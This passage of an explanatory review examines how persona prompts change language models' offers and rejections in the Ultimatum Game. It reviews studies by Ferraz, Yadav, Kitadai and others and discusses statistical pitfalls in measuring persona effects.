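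Another option is to resample the data. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, randomly draws whole groups of related answers instead of single answers. For a persona test, it would draw ten wordings with replacement, keep all the answers to each, recalculate the difference and repeat the process many times. The spread of the results gives the interval.

These corrections can change a paper's findings. Yadav and colleagues ran ten games for each combination of model, reasoning method and personas. When they allowed for similarity among the games within each combination, the effects of the proposer's persona remained significant, but seven of the eight significant differences between reasoning methods lost their significance.

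Researchers use different units of analysis. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as one unit. All ten wordings of the Ultimatum Game would count as one unit under that rule. The rule is sensible for a claim about how a model behaves across many tasks, but too strict for a claim about how it plays this game.

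When a study makes claims about language models in general, each model counts as one observation, and most studies test few models. According to *GYROval* (2026), standard tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12% when the sample is 11 to 20 models. Ferraz and colleagues tested 17 models, which made about 170,000 decisions in each role. That many decisions gives very narrow intervals for those models under those prompts, but the sample is still only 17 models.

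### When a model always gives the same answer

If a model without a persona already accepts every offer of 20%, a selfish persona cannot raise its acceptance rate for those offers. The model may reject some smaller offers, which would leave room for the persona to raise the rate.

A correlation is undefined when all the choices are the same, because it divides by their standard deviation, which is then zero. Five of the models that Ferraz and colleagues tested as responders accepted every offer under every persona, and they were left out of the comparison of correlations, even though they are the models in which the persona most plainly failed to change the choice. The difference in rates and the mutual information are still defined for these models, and both are zero.

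The odds ratio fails when either persona always gives the same answer, because one of the odds is then infinite. Statisticians often add 0.5 to each count to avoid this. If the model accepts 200 of 200 offers under one persona and 180 of 200 under the other, the adjusted odds ratio is about 46. That figure depends heavily on the added 0.5, so the raw counts are more informative.

If a provider reveals token probabilities, the tester can read the probability of "accept" directly. Miller recommends this for tests in which the model answers without reasoning first. Using the probability removes the random variation between runs and can reveal a change from 99% to 99.99% that 200 trials would probably miss.

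Empty categories cause more trouble when software assigns them a value. In an October 2026 correction, Yadav and colleagues explained that their original analysis included combinations that never occurred, such as a greedy proposer who called its opening offer generous. The software estimated the average for each empty combination as exactly zero, with no uncertainty, and comparisons with those combinations came out as highly significant. The published paper had therefore reported that greedy proposers came closer to human norms when they departed from their persona, but the corrected analysis showed the reverse.

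### Averages that hide an effect

An average across models can show no effect even if the persona strongly affects each one. If a selfish persona raises acceptance from 50% to 90% in one model and lowers it from 90% to 50% in another, the combined rate is 70% with or without the persona. Ferraz and colleagues found something similar among responders, where the correlation between selfishness and acceptance averaged close to zero but was −0.69 in one model. Differences in how the models reacted to the persona explained 26% of the variance in acceptance, compared with 4% for the persona's overall effect.

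Averaging over persona levels can hide an effect in the same way. If acceptance rates are 70%, 90% and 70% at low, medium and high selfishness, the correlation between selfishness and acceptance is zero because the rise and fall cancel out. The mutual information is 0.04 bits, ten times the figure for acceptances in the main example. Plotting the acceptance rate at each level would show the pattern.

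Odds ratios "per standard deviation" are hard to compare between models and people. For people, the standard deviation reflects how much participants' scores naturally varied, while for models it depends on which persona levels the researchers chose to test. Ferraz and colleagues report odds ratios of 0.22 for models' fair offers and 0.51 for people's, but this difference is little evidence that models react more strongly to the Dark Factor. They tested levels 1 to 5 equally often, which gives a standard deviation of 1.41 levels. If each level had the same effect but they had tested only levels 1 and 5, the standard deviation would be 2 and the odds ratio about 0.11. With only levels 2, 3 and 4, the odds ratio would be about 0.41. The models' behaviour would be identical in all three cases. Reporting how often the model makes fair offers under two personas, together with the text of both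 prompts, avoids this problem.

### What to report

Testers should state their predictions before running the game and report the results for each role and each model separately. For every persona, they should give the raw counts, the number of wordings and the number of draws per wording. They can add an average across models after the separate results, but it should not replace them.

Stating predictions beforehand matters more with models than with people because trying another prompt is so easy. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that this makes false positives more likely. A tester who tries 20 ineffective personas, using an independent test at the 5% level for each, has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. Holm's method, which *evalci* offers, reduces this risk with stricter thresholds. With 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19,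 and so on until a p-value misses its threshold. The correction works only if the tester counts every comparison, including those left out of the paper.

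## Graded selfishness prompts in 17 open models

The main evidence that persona prompts change offers more than rejections comes from a February 2026 study by Ferraz and colleagues. They gave 17 language models personas at five levels of selfishness and recorded more than 400,000 decisions. The results are clear for proposers but harder to interpret for responders, partly because the paper contradicts itself about how selfish people respond to a low offer.

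### The experiment

Anyone can download the 17 models, and Ferraz and colleagues ran them on their own machines. The models include versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, and they have between 1 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Each persona prompt explained the Dark Factor (D), gave the model a score from 1 to 5 and described a person with that score. The descriptions run from someone who puts fairness before personal gain (level 1) to someone ruthless who "may even derive satisfaction from the suffering of others" (level 5). The researchers checked the spacing between levels with software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and found that neighbouring descriptions were about equally far apart. This checks only the wording, so the steps may still differ in how much selfishness they add.

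The models played the game from the German study of the Dark Factor, in which proposers offer either €20 or €8 out of €40 and responders decide only on the €8 offer. Each model made 1,000 decisions at each level and another 1,000 without a persona, in both roles and at two temperatures, for a total of 408,000 decisions (17 × 6 × 1,000 × 2 × 2). The 4,166 people in the German study provide the human comparison.

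| Level | Character | Equal offers | Acceptances of €8 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Puts fairness and cooperation first | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | Sometimes selfish, but prefers to cooperate | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | Balances own interests with other people's | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | Puts own gain first and will exploit others | 18% | 86% |
| 5 | Ruthless, and may enjoy others' suffering | 17% | 75% |
| None | No-persona baseline | about 70% | about 82% |

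The acceptance rate for level 2 can be calculated from the rates for the other four levels and the overall rate of 80%. The journal article doesn't report figures for the baseline runs, which had no persona, and its overall rates cover only the persona runs. In a working paper from November 2025, Ferraz and colleagues gave overall rates for both kinds of run combined. Subtracting the persona runs from the combined totals leaves about 23,800 equal offers in 34,000 baseline runs, or 70%. The same method gives a baseline acceptance rate of 82%.

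Both baseline figures are doubtful measures of the models' default behavior. The baseline prompt instructed proposers to base their choice "only on expected acceptance and payoff", which gave them a selfish goal. The appendix prints the same baseline prompt for responders. This is probably a mistake, but if responders did receive that prompt, the 82% figure doesn't measure acceptance.

### Offers fell in every model

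The level 1 persona raised the share of equal offers about 21 percentage points above the 70% baseline, and the level 5 persona lowered it about 53 points below. People in the German study differed in the same direction. When Ferraz and colleagues sorted them into five groups by D score, 90% of the lowest group offered half, compared with 34% of the highest.

The models' drop from level 1 to level 5 was about a third larger than the difference between those two groups of people, so the researchers conclude that models are more sensitive to D than people are. The comparison treats the level 5 prompt as equivalent to a score in the highest human group, but the study doesn't establish that equivalence. A milder description at level 5 would probably have produced a smaller drop.

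The direction of the effect is more certain. Equal offers became less common as D rose in all 17 models, although the correlation ranged from almost zero (−0.04) to −0.87. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, all 17 would move in the predicted direction only once in about 131,000 tries. Several models belong to the same family, so the 17 results are not independent, but chance is still a very unlikely explanation.

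The gradual decline in the average comes largely from models that switched abruptly at different levels. In the working paper, Ferraz and colleagues recorded the first level at which each model offered an even split less than 50% of the time. Two models were below 50% at level 1, seven more fell below it at level 2 or 3, and another five at level 4. DeepSeek 1.5B, Dolphin 3 and Llama 3.2 never fell below 50%. The journal article instead reports that all 14 switches happened at level 3 or earlier. At the two highest levels, 12 of the 17 models chose the selfish split more than 99% of the time.

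A few models barely used one of the options. Gemma 3 1B offered half in only 2% of its persona runs, so it can't have done so in more than about 10% of runs even with the level 1 persona.

The example answer at the end of the proposer prompt may also have enlarged the persona effect. In it, a player with a low D score chooses the equal split because the player values fairness. This gave proposers a hint about how D relates to the choice. The responder prompt had no example, so responders had to work out the relation themselves. The researchers report no runs without the example, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the roles it explains.

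### Acceptance rose and then fell

Acceptance rates varied considerably by level and by model, although Ferraz and colleagues describe them in the abstract as "uniformly high" at about 80% regardless of personality. Acceptance rose from 69% to 92% and then fell to 75% across the levels. The rates for individual models ranged from 20% for Llama 2 Uncensored to 100% for the five models that accepted every offer under every persona.

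Those five models make the average acceptance rates at different levels closer to each other. The other 12 accepted about 56% of the time at level 1, 88% at level 3 and 65% at level 5. The 32-point difference between levels 1 and 3 is smaller than the effect on offers, but acceptance still varied considerably between personas.

People behaved differently. Their acceptance rate fell by 76 percentage points from the lowest D group to the highest. The highest group must have been fairly small, since 81% of all human responders accepted.

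The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in choices each factor explained. The persona level explained 37% of the variation in offers and 4% in responses. Both figures can be derived from the table by dividing the variance of the rates across persona levels by the total variance of a yes-or-no choice, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for an overall rate *p*. For responses, the five acceptance rates vary around 80% with a variance of about 0.0063, and the total variance is 0.16, which gives 4%. For offers, 0.093 divided by 0.25 gives 37%.

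But the 4% for responses leaves out another 26% that came from personas affecting different models in different ways. For offers, the 37% leaves out another 22%. The totals are 30% for responses and 59% for offers, and they are more informative than the 4% and 37% for someone who plans to use one particular model. They suggest that the persona mattered about half as much to responders as to proposers, rather than a ninth as much.

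Some models reacted in opposite ways, which an average across all 17 hides. In Qwen 2.5, acceptance fell as D rose (correlation −0.69), as it did in people (−0.31), and the model accepted less than half the time from level 4 onward. Five other models accepted less than half the time at level 1, where the persona is fairest.

Ferraz and colleagues also gave each model a human-likeness score, but the published scores are inconsistent. In the results section, DeepSeek 1.5B has the highest average across the two roles, at 0.89, but in the discussion the highest average is 0.73. The scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to stand in for people.

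### A hypothesis that reverses the human data

The paper's second hypothesis is that personas with a higher D will accept unfair offers more often. This rests on the mistaken description of the German results by Ferraz and colleagues. People with high D scores rejected more offers.

The models' odds of acceptance rose slightly, by a factor of 1.20 per standard deviation. The researchers rejected the hypothesis because this effect was weak and acceptance did not rise steadily from level to level. Even this slight rise is in the opposite direction to the human data. Their broader conclusion, that the models as a group did not respond to D as people do, holds whether the result is judged against the hypothesis or the human data.

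The mistake matters more in a follow-up experiment, which tested whether clearer personas would make responders react more strongly. The researchers rewrote the five descriptions to include what each character would think about the payoffs, and ran these "strong" prompts on Dolphin 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Phi 4. The new level 1 responder feels compelled to act against unfair treatment even at a personal cost. The level 5 responder sees no value in costly punishment and considers €8 "objectively better" than nothing. Every strong responder prompt also stated that this was the only chance to punish the other player's greed.

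The responders largely followed the new descriptions. In these five models, the average correlation between D and acceptance rose from −0.29 with the original prompts to +0.46 with the new ones, a change of 0.75, although the paper gives it as 0.65. For proposers, whose offers already followed the persona closely, the correlation changed less, from −0.57 to −0.70.

All five models also moved further from human acceptance rates, which Ferraz and colleagues present as a drawback of making a model follow its persona more closely. This experiment is weak evidence for such a trade-off. People with high D scores reject more, but the strong prompts gave high-D characters reasons to accept, so a model that followed them perfectly would have reversed the human result. Prompts in which the high-D character wants to punish a greedy proposer might have brought the models closer to both the persona and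 the human data.

The original prompts had done surprisingly well on this measure, with an average correlation of −0.29 in the five models, close to the −0.31 found in people. The match may not extend to other models, because the five varied widely around that average and the researchers had picked them partly because some were among the most human-like. Still, the original persona text could produce a human-like pattern in some of them.

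The strong prompts nearly tell the model what to choose, so they are mainly useful for checking what the models can do. Changing the character's description, but not the payoffs, could make models that had mostly accepted €8 reject it.

### What the models wrote about their choices

After each decision, the models wrote one or two sentences of justification. Ferraz and colleagues counted the most common words at each level. "Fairness" appeared in 89% of justifications at level 1 and 9% at level 5, and "cooperation" fell from 62% to 0.2%. "Gain" rose from 30% to 73%, and "high" from 4% to 72%. The vocabulary shifted steadily in both roles, while acceptance went up and then down.

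The researchers also compared how often self-interested words appeared at each level with how often the models made the matching choice. The correlation was 0.89 for proposers and 0.37 for responders. Each correlation is based on only five points, one per level, so the responder figure could easily have been quite different.

Ferraz and colleagues interpret the mismatch to mean that the models take in the persona and reason accordingly, but that habits from training hold back the responder's choice. The justifications are weak evidence for this, because the models had to state their decision before justifying it.

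The prompts also supplied much of the vocabulary. The level 1 description contains the words "fairness" and "cooperation", and the instructions asked for a justification based on the persona's traits. A model could meet that request by repeating the description, whichever option it had chosen. The use of "high" probably rose because a model at level 5 can justify any choice by mentioning its high D score. The example answer for proposers justified its choice in the same way, by mentioning a low D score.

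The justifications show that the models were still tracking the persona at the end of their answers, so responders had not overlooked the prompt.

### GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1

To check larger commercial systems, Ferraz and colleagues ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Each model made 200 decisions per role, or about 40 per level.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 both offered half every time at levels 1 and 2, and never at levels 3 to 5. As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted every offer under every persona, while GPT-4.1 switched erratically between accepting and rejecting, with a correlation of −0.29 between D and acceptance. The persona's effect therefore differed most between proposing and responding in GPT-5.1.

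The sample is small enough that a model with a 95% chance of offering half would still do so in all 40 runs about one time in eight. The larger limitation is that models could choose between only two offers, €8 and €20. At level 3, where the character balances its own interests with other people's, a model that would otherwise have offered €15 had to pick one of these, so the all-or-nothing results may partly reflect the lack of options in between.

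The researchers take the abrupt switch as a sign that these models lack human strategic nuance. But the smooth human curve is an average over about 2,000 people, each of whom made one choice. Each person might also switch abruptly as they became gradually more selfish, and the average could still be smooth if people switched at different points. The abrupt switch therefore doesn't clearly show that a model is less human.

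### Why responders reacted less

Ferraz and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the payoffs. A responder knows that accepting pays €8 and rejecting pays nothing, whereas a proposer has to guess how the other player will react. They think a persona can therefore influence the proposer's ambiguous choice much more than the responder's explicit one.

The idea comes from personality psychology, where researchers call a situation "strong" if it makes clear what to do and "weak" if it leaves people to decide for themselves. Personality is supposed to matter more in weak situations. Cooper and Withey (2009) examined the evidence in *The Strong Situation Hypothesis* and found that psychologists make this claim more confidently than their evidence justifies. Meyer, Kelly and Bowling (2018) are more favourable and write that many studies support the general idea, though psychologists often treat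 it as a truism.

Even if explicit payoffs suppress the effect of personality in general, the human results from this game do not fit that pattern. People faced the same explicit choice between €8 and nothing, so D should have predicted their responses less strongly than their offers. Instead, it predicted responses more strongly (odds ratio of 0.40, compared with 0.51 for offers). In the working paper, Ferraz and colleagues acknowledge that human responders react to D and suggest that models lack the mechanisms behind human punishment. That may be true, but it attributes the models' behavior to how they differ from people rather than to explicit payoffs.

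Based on their account, the researchers predict that personas should have stronger effects in games with ambiguous payoffs, such as the Dictator Game. That game is an odd example because its payoffs are more explicit than a proposer's: nobody can reject a dictator's choice, so the dictator knows exactly what each option will pay. A strong persona effect there would count against the researchers' explanation.

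A better explanation for much of the pattern is that the personas did not imply a clear choice for the responder. The level 5 character wants money, which is a reason to accept, but may also enjoy harming others, which is a reason to reject. The level 1 character values fairness and might refuse an unfair split, but also rarely harms anyone, and rejecting the offer costs the proposer €32. The level 3 character has neither a strong commitment to fairness nor a taste for harm, and acts selfishly when that "seems rational". Taking the €8 is the obvious choice for this character, and acceptance was highest at level 3.

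Research on people supports the idea that rejections can come from both ends of the scale. In two large experiments, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, found that people who rejected low offers formed two distinct groups when they played as dictators, one that shared fairly and one that was spiteful. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* describes a similar division. The 263 participants who rejected at least one unfair offer were, on average, no more prosocial than the 190 who rejected none. But the 144 rejecters who had also paid to punish someone in another game were much more prosocial than average.

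If fair-minded and spiteful characters both reject low offers, acceptance should be highest somewhere in the middle, and a correlation with D will miss most of the effect. The strong prompts also fit this explanation. They spelled out what each character thought of a low offer, and the models responded accordingly. The explanation fits the five models that accepted every offer less well, since an ambiguous persona should produce at least some rejections over 10,000 runs.

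Those models may accept by default. GPT-5.1 shows the same behaviour, and the estimated baseline of 82% suggests that most of the models are inclined to accept anyway. One possible cause is that developers train chat models to be cooperative, though the study does not test this. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that acceptance declines after level 3 because safety training makes models resist extremely selfish roles. That is hard to reconcile with the proposers' choices, because such resistance should also have made them choose the selfish split less often, yet they chose it in 83% of runs at level 5.

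Because the experiment tests only an €8 offer, it cannot distinguish a fixed habit of accepting from a persona effect that changes the model's minimum acceptable offer but keeps it below €8. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a persona that raised α, the dislike of getting less than the other player, from 0.05 to 0.3 would raise that minimum from about €2 to €7.50. The model would still accept €8 every time. Likewise, a model whose minimum rose from €10 to €18 would reject €8 every time.

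Varying the offer would solve this problem. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses sums of 2 to 10 units and repeats each set-up 100 times. It finds the lowest offer each model accepts more than half the time and uses it to estimate α. Testing the five D levels this way would show whether the models that always accepted €8 had the same minimum under every persona or different minimums that were all below €8.

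## Greedy, fair, selfless and survey-based personas

In the graded-selfishness experiment, every game was one-shot and every responder received the same €8 offer. Some other researchers have used simpler personas but let the players bargain over several rounds. Others have based personas on the traits of real people instead of inventing characters.

### One model or two agents

Sreedhar and Chilton (2024), in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play five rounds for $1 each with greedy and fair personalities. In one set-up, a single model wrote strategies for both players and then narrated the game. In the other, two agents played each other, and neither was told the other's personality. Each set-up had 40 simulations per model, ten for each pairing of personalities. With GPT-4, play was human-like in 87.5% of the two-agent simulations and 50% of the single-model ones.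 The single model did worst when both players were greedy, with only one of the ten simulations counted as human-like.

Sreedhar and Chilton based their definition of "human-like" on earlier studies of people. In the first round, a fair proposer had to offer 40 to 60 cents and a greedy one less than 50, so an opening offer of 45 cents would fit either persona. A fair responder had to accept offers of 40 cents or more, and a greedy one had to accept only offers above 50 cents.

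The rule for greedy responders is much stricter. One greedy responder planned to refuse anything under 40 cents at first, lower that limit if offers stayed low, and take any positive amount in the last round. Sreedhar and Chilton counted this plan as out of character, although someone who cared only about money might well adopt it. Proposers' strategies matched their personality in every simulation, while responders' strategies did so in 60% to 87.5%, depending on the model and set-up. The stricter rule may explain part of that gap.

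### Three personas in each role

Yadav and colleagues had players bargain over a single sum of $10 for up to five rounds. After each rejection the proposer made another offer, and if the responder rejected the fifth, both got nothing. Each player was greedy, fair or selfless, which gave nine pairings.

Six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, played every pairing under five reasoning conditions. Two conditions asked for no reasoning and step-by-step reasoning, respectively. The other three asked players to describe their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. The models played ten games for each combination, for a total of 2,700.

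The persona prompt defined a fair person as "willing to share equally" and a selfless person as "willing to give everything to others". These definitions nearly determine what a proposer should offer, but they don't cover refusing an offer. For every persona, the proposer's prompt also included the sentence "Your goal is to maximize your share of the money". This goal contradicts the selfless persona and fits poorly with the fair one.

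Players labeled each move with a strategy from a list, such as "Propose fairly". The labels on opening offers usually matched the persona. Fair proposers chose the fair label in 848 of 900 games, greedy proposers chose a greedy one in 896 of 899, and selfless proposers chose a generous one in 740 of 899. But a proposer can call an offer of any size generous, so the label is more like a self-report than a choice of how much to offer.

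The amounts matched the personas less well. Yadav and colleagues expected greedy proposers to offer 30% or less, but they settled on offers averaging 36% to 40%. Selfless proposers often gave less than the expected 70%. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative makes both personas less extreme. That might explain why greedy proposers gave more than expected, but it is a less natural explanation for why selfless proposers gave less, which the instruction to maximise their own share could explain more simply.

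### What the correction changed

The October 2026 correction reversed the original finding that greedy proposers came closer to the expected shares when they acted out of character. It also withdrew a claim that players missed the expected shares when staying in character meant rejecting a fair offer. In the corrected results, players of all three personas came closer to expectations when their label fitted their persona. The one clear exception among responders was that selfless players came closer when they called the offers they accepted fair than when they called them unfavourable. The list of labels did not specify whom an offer was unfavourable to, so some may have misread that label.

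The corrected finding is almost true by definition, because a proposer who chooses the fair label will usually offer about half, and Yadav and colleagues expected the same of a fair proposer.

The corrected figures also suggest that greedy proposers' opening offers matched their persona. Three of these proposers labelled their opening offer fair, and those offers fell $1.93 further outside the expected range than the offers labelled greedy. An equal split falls $2 outside that range, so if the three fair offers were equal splits, the greedy ones fell outside it by only about seven cents on average.

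This is hard to reconcile with the paper's main regression, in which greedy proposers' opening offers were $0.62 further from their target than fair proposers' offers. The regression may count an offer of $2 as a $1 miss because it is below $3, even though $2 is within the expected range.

### Newer models open greedily and settle for half

In an appendix, Yadav and colleagues report tests of greedy and selfless proposers with four newer models: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.2. They used two of the reasoning conditions and ran ten games for each combination, or 120 games per model. The table shows the average accepted offer from greedy proposers under the no-reasoning prompt.

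| Model | Fair responder | Greedy responder | Selfless responder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26% | 18% | 33% |

With a greedy persona, Claude opened with low offers to fair and greedy responders and agreed to an equal split only at or near the end of the game, after repeated rejections. Yadav and colleagues write that Claude proposed equal splits to these responders despite its persona, but their figures show that the average opening offer was in the expected range of 30% or less in every greedy condition, for all four models. Claude's games against fair and greedy responders lasted 4.9 to 5 rounds, which implies that its early offers were rejected. Selfless responders accepted its first offer of about 10%.

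In three of the four models, only the selfless responder persona had a large effect on the outcome. Fair and greedy responders got almost the same amount. A fair responder might hold out on principle and a greedy one to get more money, but we can't tell these motives apart from the final split.

The selfless persona also had less effect in two models when the prompt asked players to describe both sides' state of mind. The average offer that selfless responders accepted rose from 15% to 45% in Gemini and from 20% to 42% in GPT-5.2. These responders rejected low offers that a selfless character should have accepted.

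Selfless proposers varied more. Without prompted reasoning, Claude gave away the entire $10 whatever the responder's persona. Gemini gave greedy responders the full amount but gave fair responders 83%. When it described both players' states of mind, it gave fair responders 64%, below the expected 70%.

GPT-5.4 nano often failed to reach a deal. Without prompted reasoning, only 30% of its games between a selfless proposer and a fair or greedy responder ended in a deal. In the three games that ended in a deal with a greedy responder, the selfless proposer got all the money. The model may have confused the two players' shares, in which case these games are weak evidence of how it responds to a persona.

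### Which shares count as in character

Yadav and colleagues set the expected shares by judgement, so it is doubtful that greedy proposers failed by settling on offers of 36% to 40%. In Cameron's Indonesian data, a proposer who cared only about money would do best by offering about 36%, which would not be greedy enough by the standard that Yadav and colleagues use.

The expectations for responders are more questionable. Yadav and colleagues expected a greedy responder to accept only offers of 60% or more, but a responder who cares only about money should take any positive offer in the last round. They expected a selfless responder to accept offers of 40% or less, so accepting an equal split also fails to meet their expectation. An altruist, as defined by the earlier formulas, would accept both small and large offers.

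A tester can compare personas directly instead of relying on these targets. In Claude's games, replacing a fair responder with a selfless one lowered the accepted offer by 40 percentage points.

### Rejections that cost nothing

In the game that Yadav and colleagues used, rejecting an offer in the first four rounds doesn't necessarily lose the responder money, as it would in a one-shot game, because the same $10 is still available in the next round. A responder who turns down $2 in the first round and accepts $5 in the fifth gains $3 by waiting. Rejection is therefore a bargaining move that a selfish player has good reason to make, rather than a punishment at the responder's own expense.

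In one published transcript, a Llama 3.3 responder with a greedy persona rejects an offer of $2. Its reasoning describes the offer as a starting point from which the proposer may "negotiate down". This is sound in this game but would be a mistake in a one-shot game.

Some responders rejected offers of the whole $10. When Claude's selfless proposers offered everything to fair responders, the games lasted 4.6 rounds on average before the responders accepted the full amount. The responders could reject the unequal split for several rounds without losing any money.

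Rejections are informative in the standard game because the responder gives up money, and here only a rejection in the fifth round has that consequence. A researcher could analyse fifth-round decisions separately, although the players would already have a history of four offers and refusals. Rejections in earlier rounds can't be compared with human rejection rates from one-shot games or show whether a persona would make a model give up money to punish someone.

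The "acceptance rate" also has a different meaning in this experiment. It is the proportion of games that ended in a deal within five rounds, even if the responder rejected several offers first. Two fair players always reached a deal, and two greedy players reached one in 93.7% of games.

### Personas built from measured traits

Researchers can also take personas from data on real people. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) used a survey that measured 21 behavioural traits in 1,000 people in the United States, with money at stake. The traits included altruism, trust, attitudes to risk, willingness to punish others, and dislike of having more or less than someone else. Each of 1,000 agents received one person's trait measurements, age, gender, country and score on a reasoning test.

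The agents played a one-shot game for 100 coins. Responders judged 1,000 offers from an earlier experiment with people, which also provided the human benchmark. Kitadai and colleagues compared agents given no persona, six of the 21 traits, or all 21.

Without personas, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered 40 coins almost every time, GPT-4o's offers centred on 40, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet most often offered 50. All three accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins. With personas, they rejected low offers more often, and their acceptance rate rose more gradually as offers increased, as it does among people.

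Kitadai and colleagues measured the match using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values in one distribution would have to move, on average, to reproduce another. The table shows how much the personas reduced the distance from the human results.

| Model | Proposers, 6 traits | Proposers, 21 traits | Responders, 6 traits | Responders, 21 traits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 18% | 53% | 69% |
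| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14% | 13% | 36% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 23% | 64% | 24% |

Responders improved more than proposers in every comparison, though only barely for Gemini with 21 traits. The table measures how human-like the choices were, not how much the personas changed them, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Ferraz and colleagues' finding that personas affected offers more than responses. The personas also described traits directly relevant to rejecting an offer, such as a dislike of having less than someone else. This fits the idea that responders react weakly when their persona doesn't imply a clear choice.

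The explanations also conflict. Ferraz and colleagues argue that a persona has more influence on proposers because they have to guess how the responder will react. Kitadai and colleagues argue that the same guesswork makes proposers harder to steer with a list of traits. Both groups proposed their explanation after seeing the results, and neither tested it separately.

Some of the improvement may come simply from giving the agents different prompts. Kitadai and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness, and gave every proposer without a persona the same prompt, so those proposers' offers were bound to vary less than people's. Almost any set of varied personas would have spread the offers out. Running the same agents with randomly generated trait values would show how much of the improvement comes from the real measurements.

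### Profiles from the World Values Survey

Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, built personas from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their lives and attitudes. The personas included details such as country, age, education, income, religion and social class. Most of the paper is about other simulations, but it includes a small experiment with the Ultimatum Game.

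In a single round, the average offer was 41% of the sum, close to what people typically offer. In a separate test, 300 pairs played ten rounds, and the average offer fell from 40.0% in the first to 26.9% in the last. The rejection rate peaked at 19.0% in the seventh round and fell to about 2% by the end.

By the tenth round, the agents offered little and rejected almost nothing, which is closer to the selfish equilibrium than their initial play. Guan and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with human experiments on repeated play. The evidence for that is mixed, because players in the 100-round experiment that Güth and Kocher describe moved towards equal shares.

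The results also don't show what the profiles contributed, because Guan and colleagues report no runs without them and don't break down the Ultimatum Game results by profile. An average near 40% could come from the model alone, as it did for Gemini in Kitadai and colleagues' experiment. Guan and colleagues advise treating the simulation's output as hypotheses to test, not as evidence about real societies.

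### Why matching a population is not enough

Suppose that 80 of 100 people offer half of the sum and the other 20 offer 20% of it. A researcher builds an agent from each person's traits, and the agents' offers have the same distribution as the people's. But if the agents making low offers are a random 20 of the 100, an agent will make the same offer as its human counterpart only 68% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Guessing "half" for everyone, without using the personas, would be right 80% of the time.

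A distance between distributions can't show whether the selfish or the generous personas made the low offers, because the distribution would be the same if the agents swapped offers.

Checking whether a persona predicts its own agent's choices requires no human game results. Kitadai and colleagues could test whether agents with a strong dislike of having less rejected more low offers than agents with a weak one, but they report only how closely the agents as a group matched people. They acknowledge that they could not check whether an agent predicts the choices of the real person behind it, because their trait data and game results came from different people.

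Studies of other tasks suggest that predicting individuals is much harder than matching a group. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested agents built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the average correlation between the agents' answers and those of the people they were modeled on was only 0.20.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, examined four datasets, including one from those 19 studies. They subtracted the average human answer to each question, leaving only how far each person differed from the average. The models' predictions explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variance in these differences. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model.

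Random changes in people's answers explain only part of this. In a dataset where people answered the same questions twice, about 61% of the variance in the differences was stable. The models' predictions became almost useless when Ahn and colleagues reassigned the personas to other people, so the personas did contain some information.

In one of their results, the two kinds of match moved in opposite directions. Further training of GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the typical spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the model became worse at predicting how a particular person would differ from others on a particular question, and the share of variance these predictions explained fell from 4.3% to 1.7%.

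Most personality traits barely predict how people respond to low offers, so even a perfect simulation based on personality scores would often be wrong about who rejects such offers. Those errors would come from the limited information in the persona, not from the model failing to follow it.

Data already exist for testing whether a persona predicts an individual's choices in the Ultimatum Game. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 people in the United States on personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Each participant also made one offer as a proposer and six accept-or-reject decisions as a responder. Toubia and colleagues included these answers in the personas instead of setting them aside for testing, so agents built from those personas are given the choices they would need to predict.

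A researcher could remove the Ultimatum Game answers from the personas, along with the Dictator Game answers, and ask each agent the same seven questions. Each agent's answers should predict its human counterpart's answers better than the other participants' average answer does, and better than the answers of an agent built from someone else. However, the participants played the Ultimatum Game only once, so the data can't show how much of each person's behaviour is stable enough to predict.

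## Comparing what a model says about itself with what it chooses

If a model's self-reported traits predicted its choices, a developer could learn how it would behave by asking it a few dozen questions. Researchers can test this with the Ultimatum Game by comparing the model's answers with the offers it makes and the ones it rejects.

### Separate conversations for the questionnaire and the game

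The tester assigns the model a persona, such as a very agreeable person, and gives it a personality questionnaire. The model then plays the game in a new conversation that starts with the same persona text. Repeating this with other personas shows whether the questionnaire scores change with the persona and whether the choices change with the scores. To check the traits a model reports by default, the tester leaves the persona text out of both conversations.

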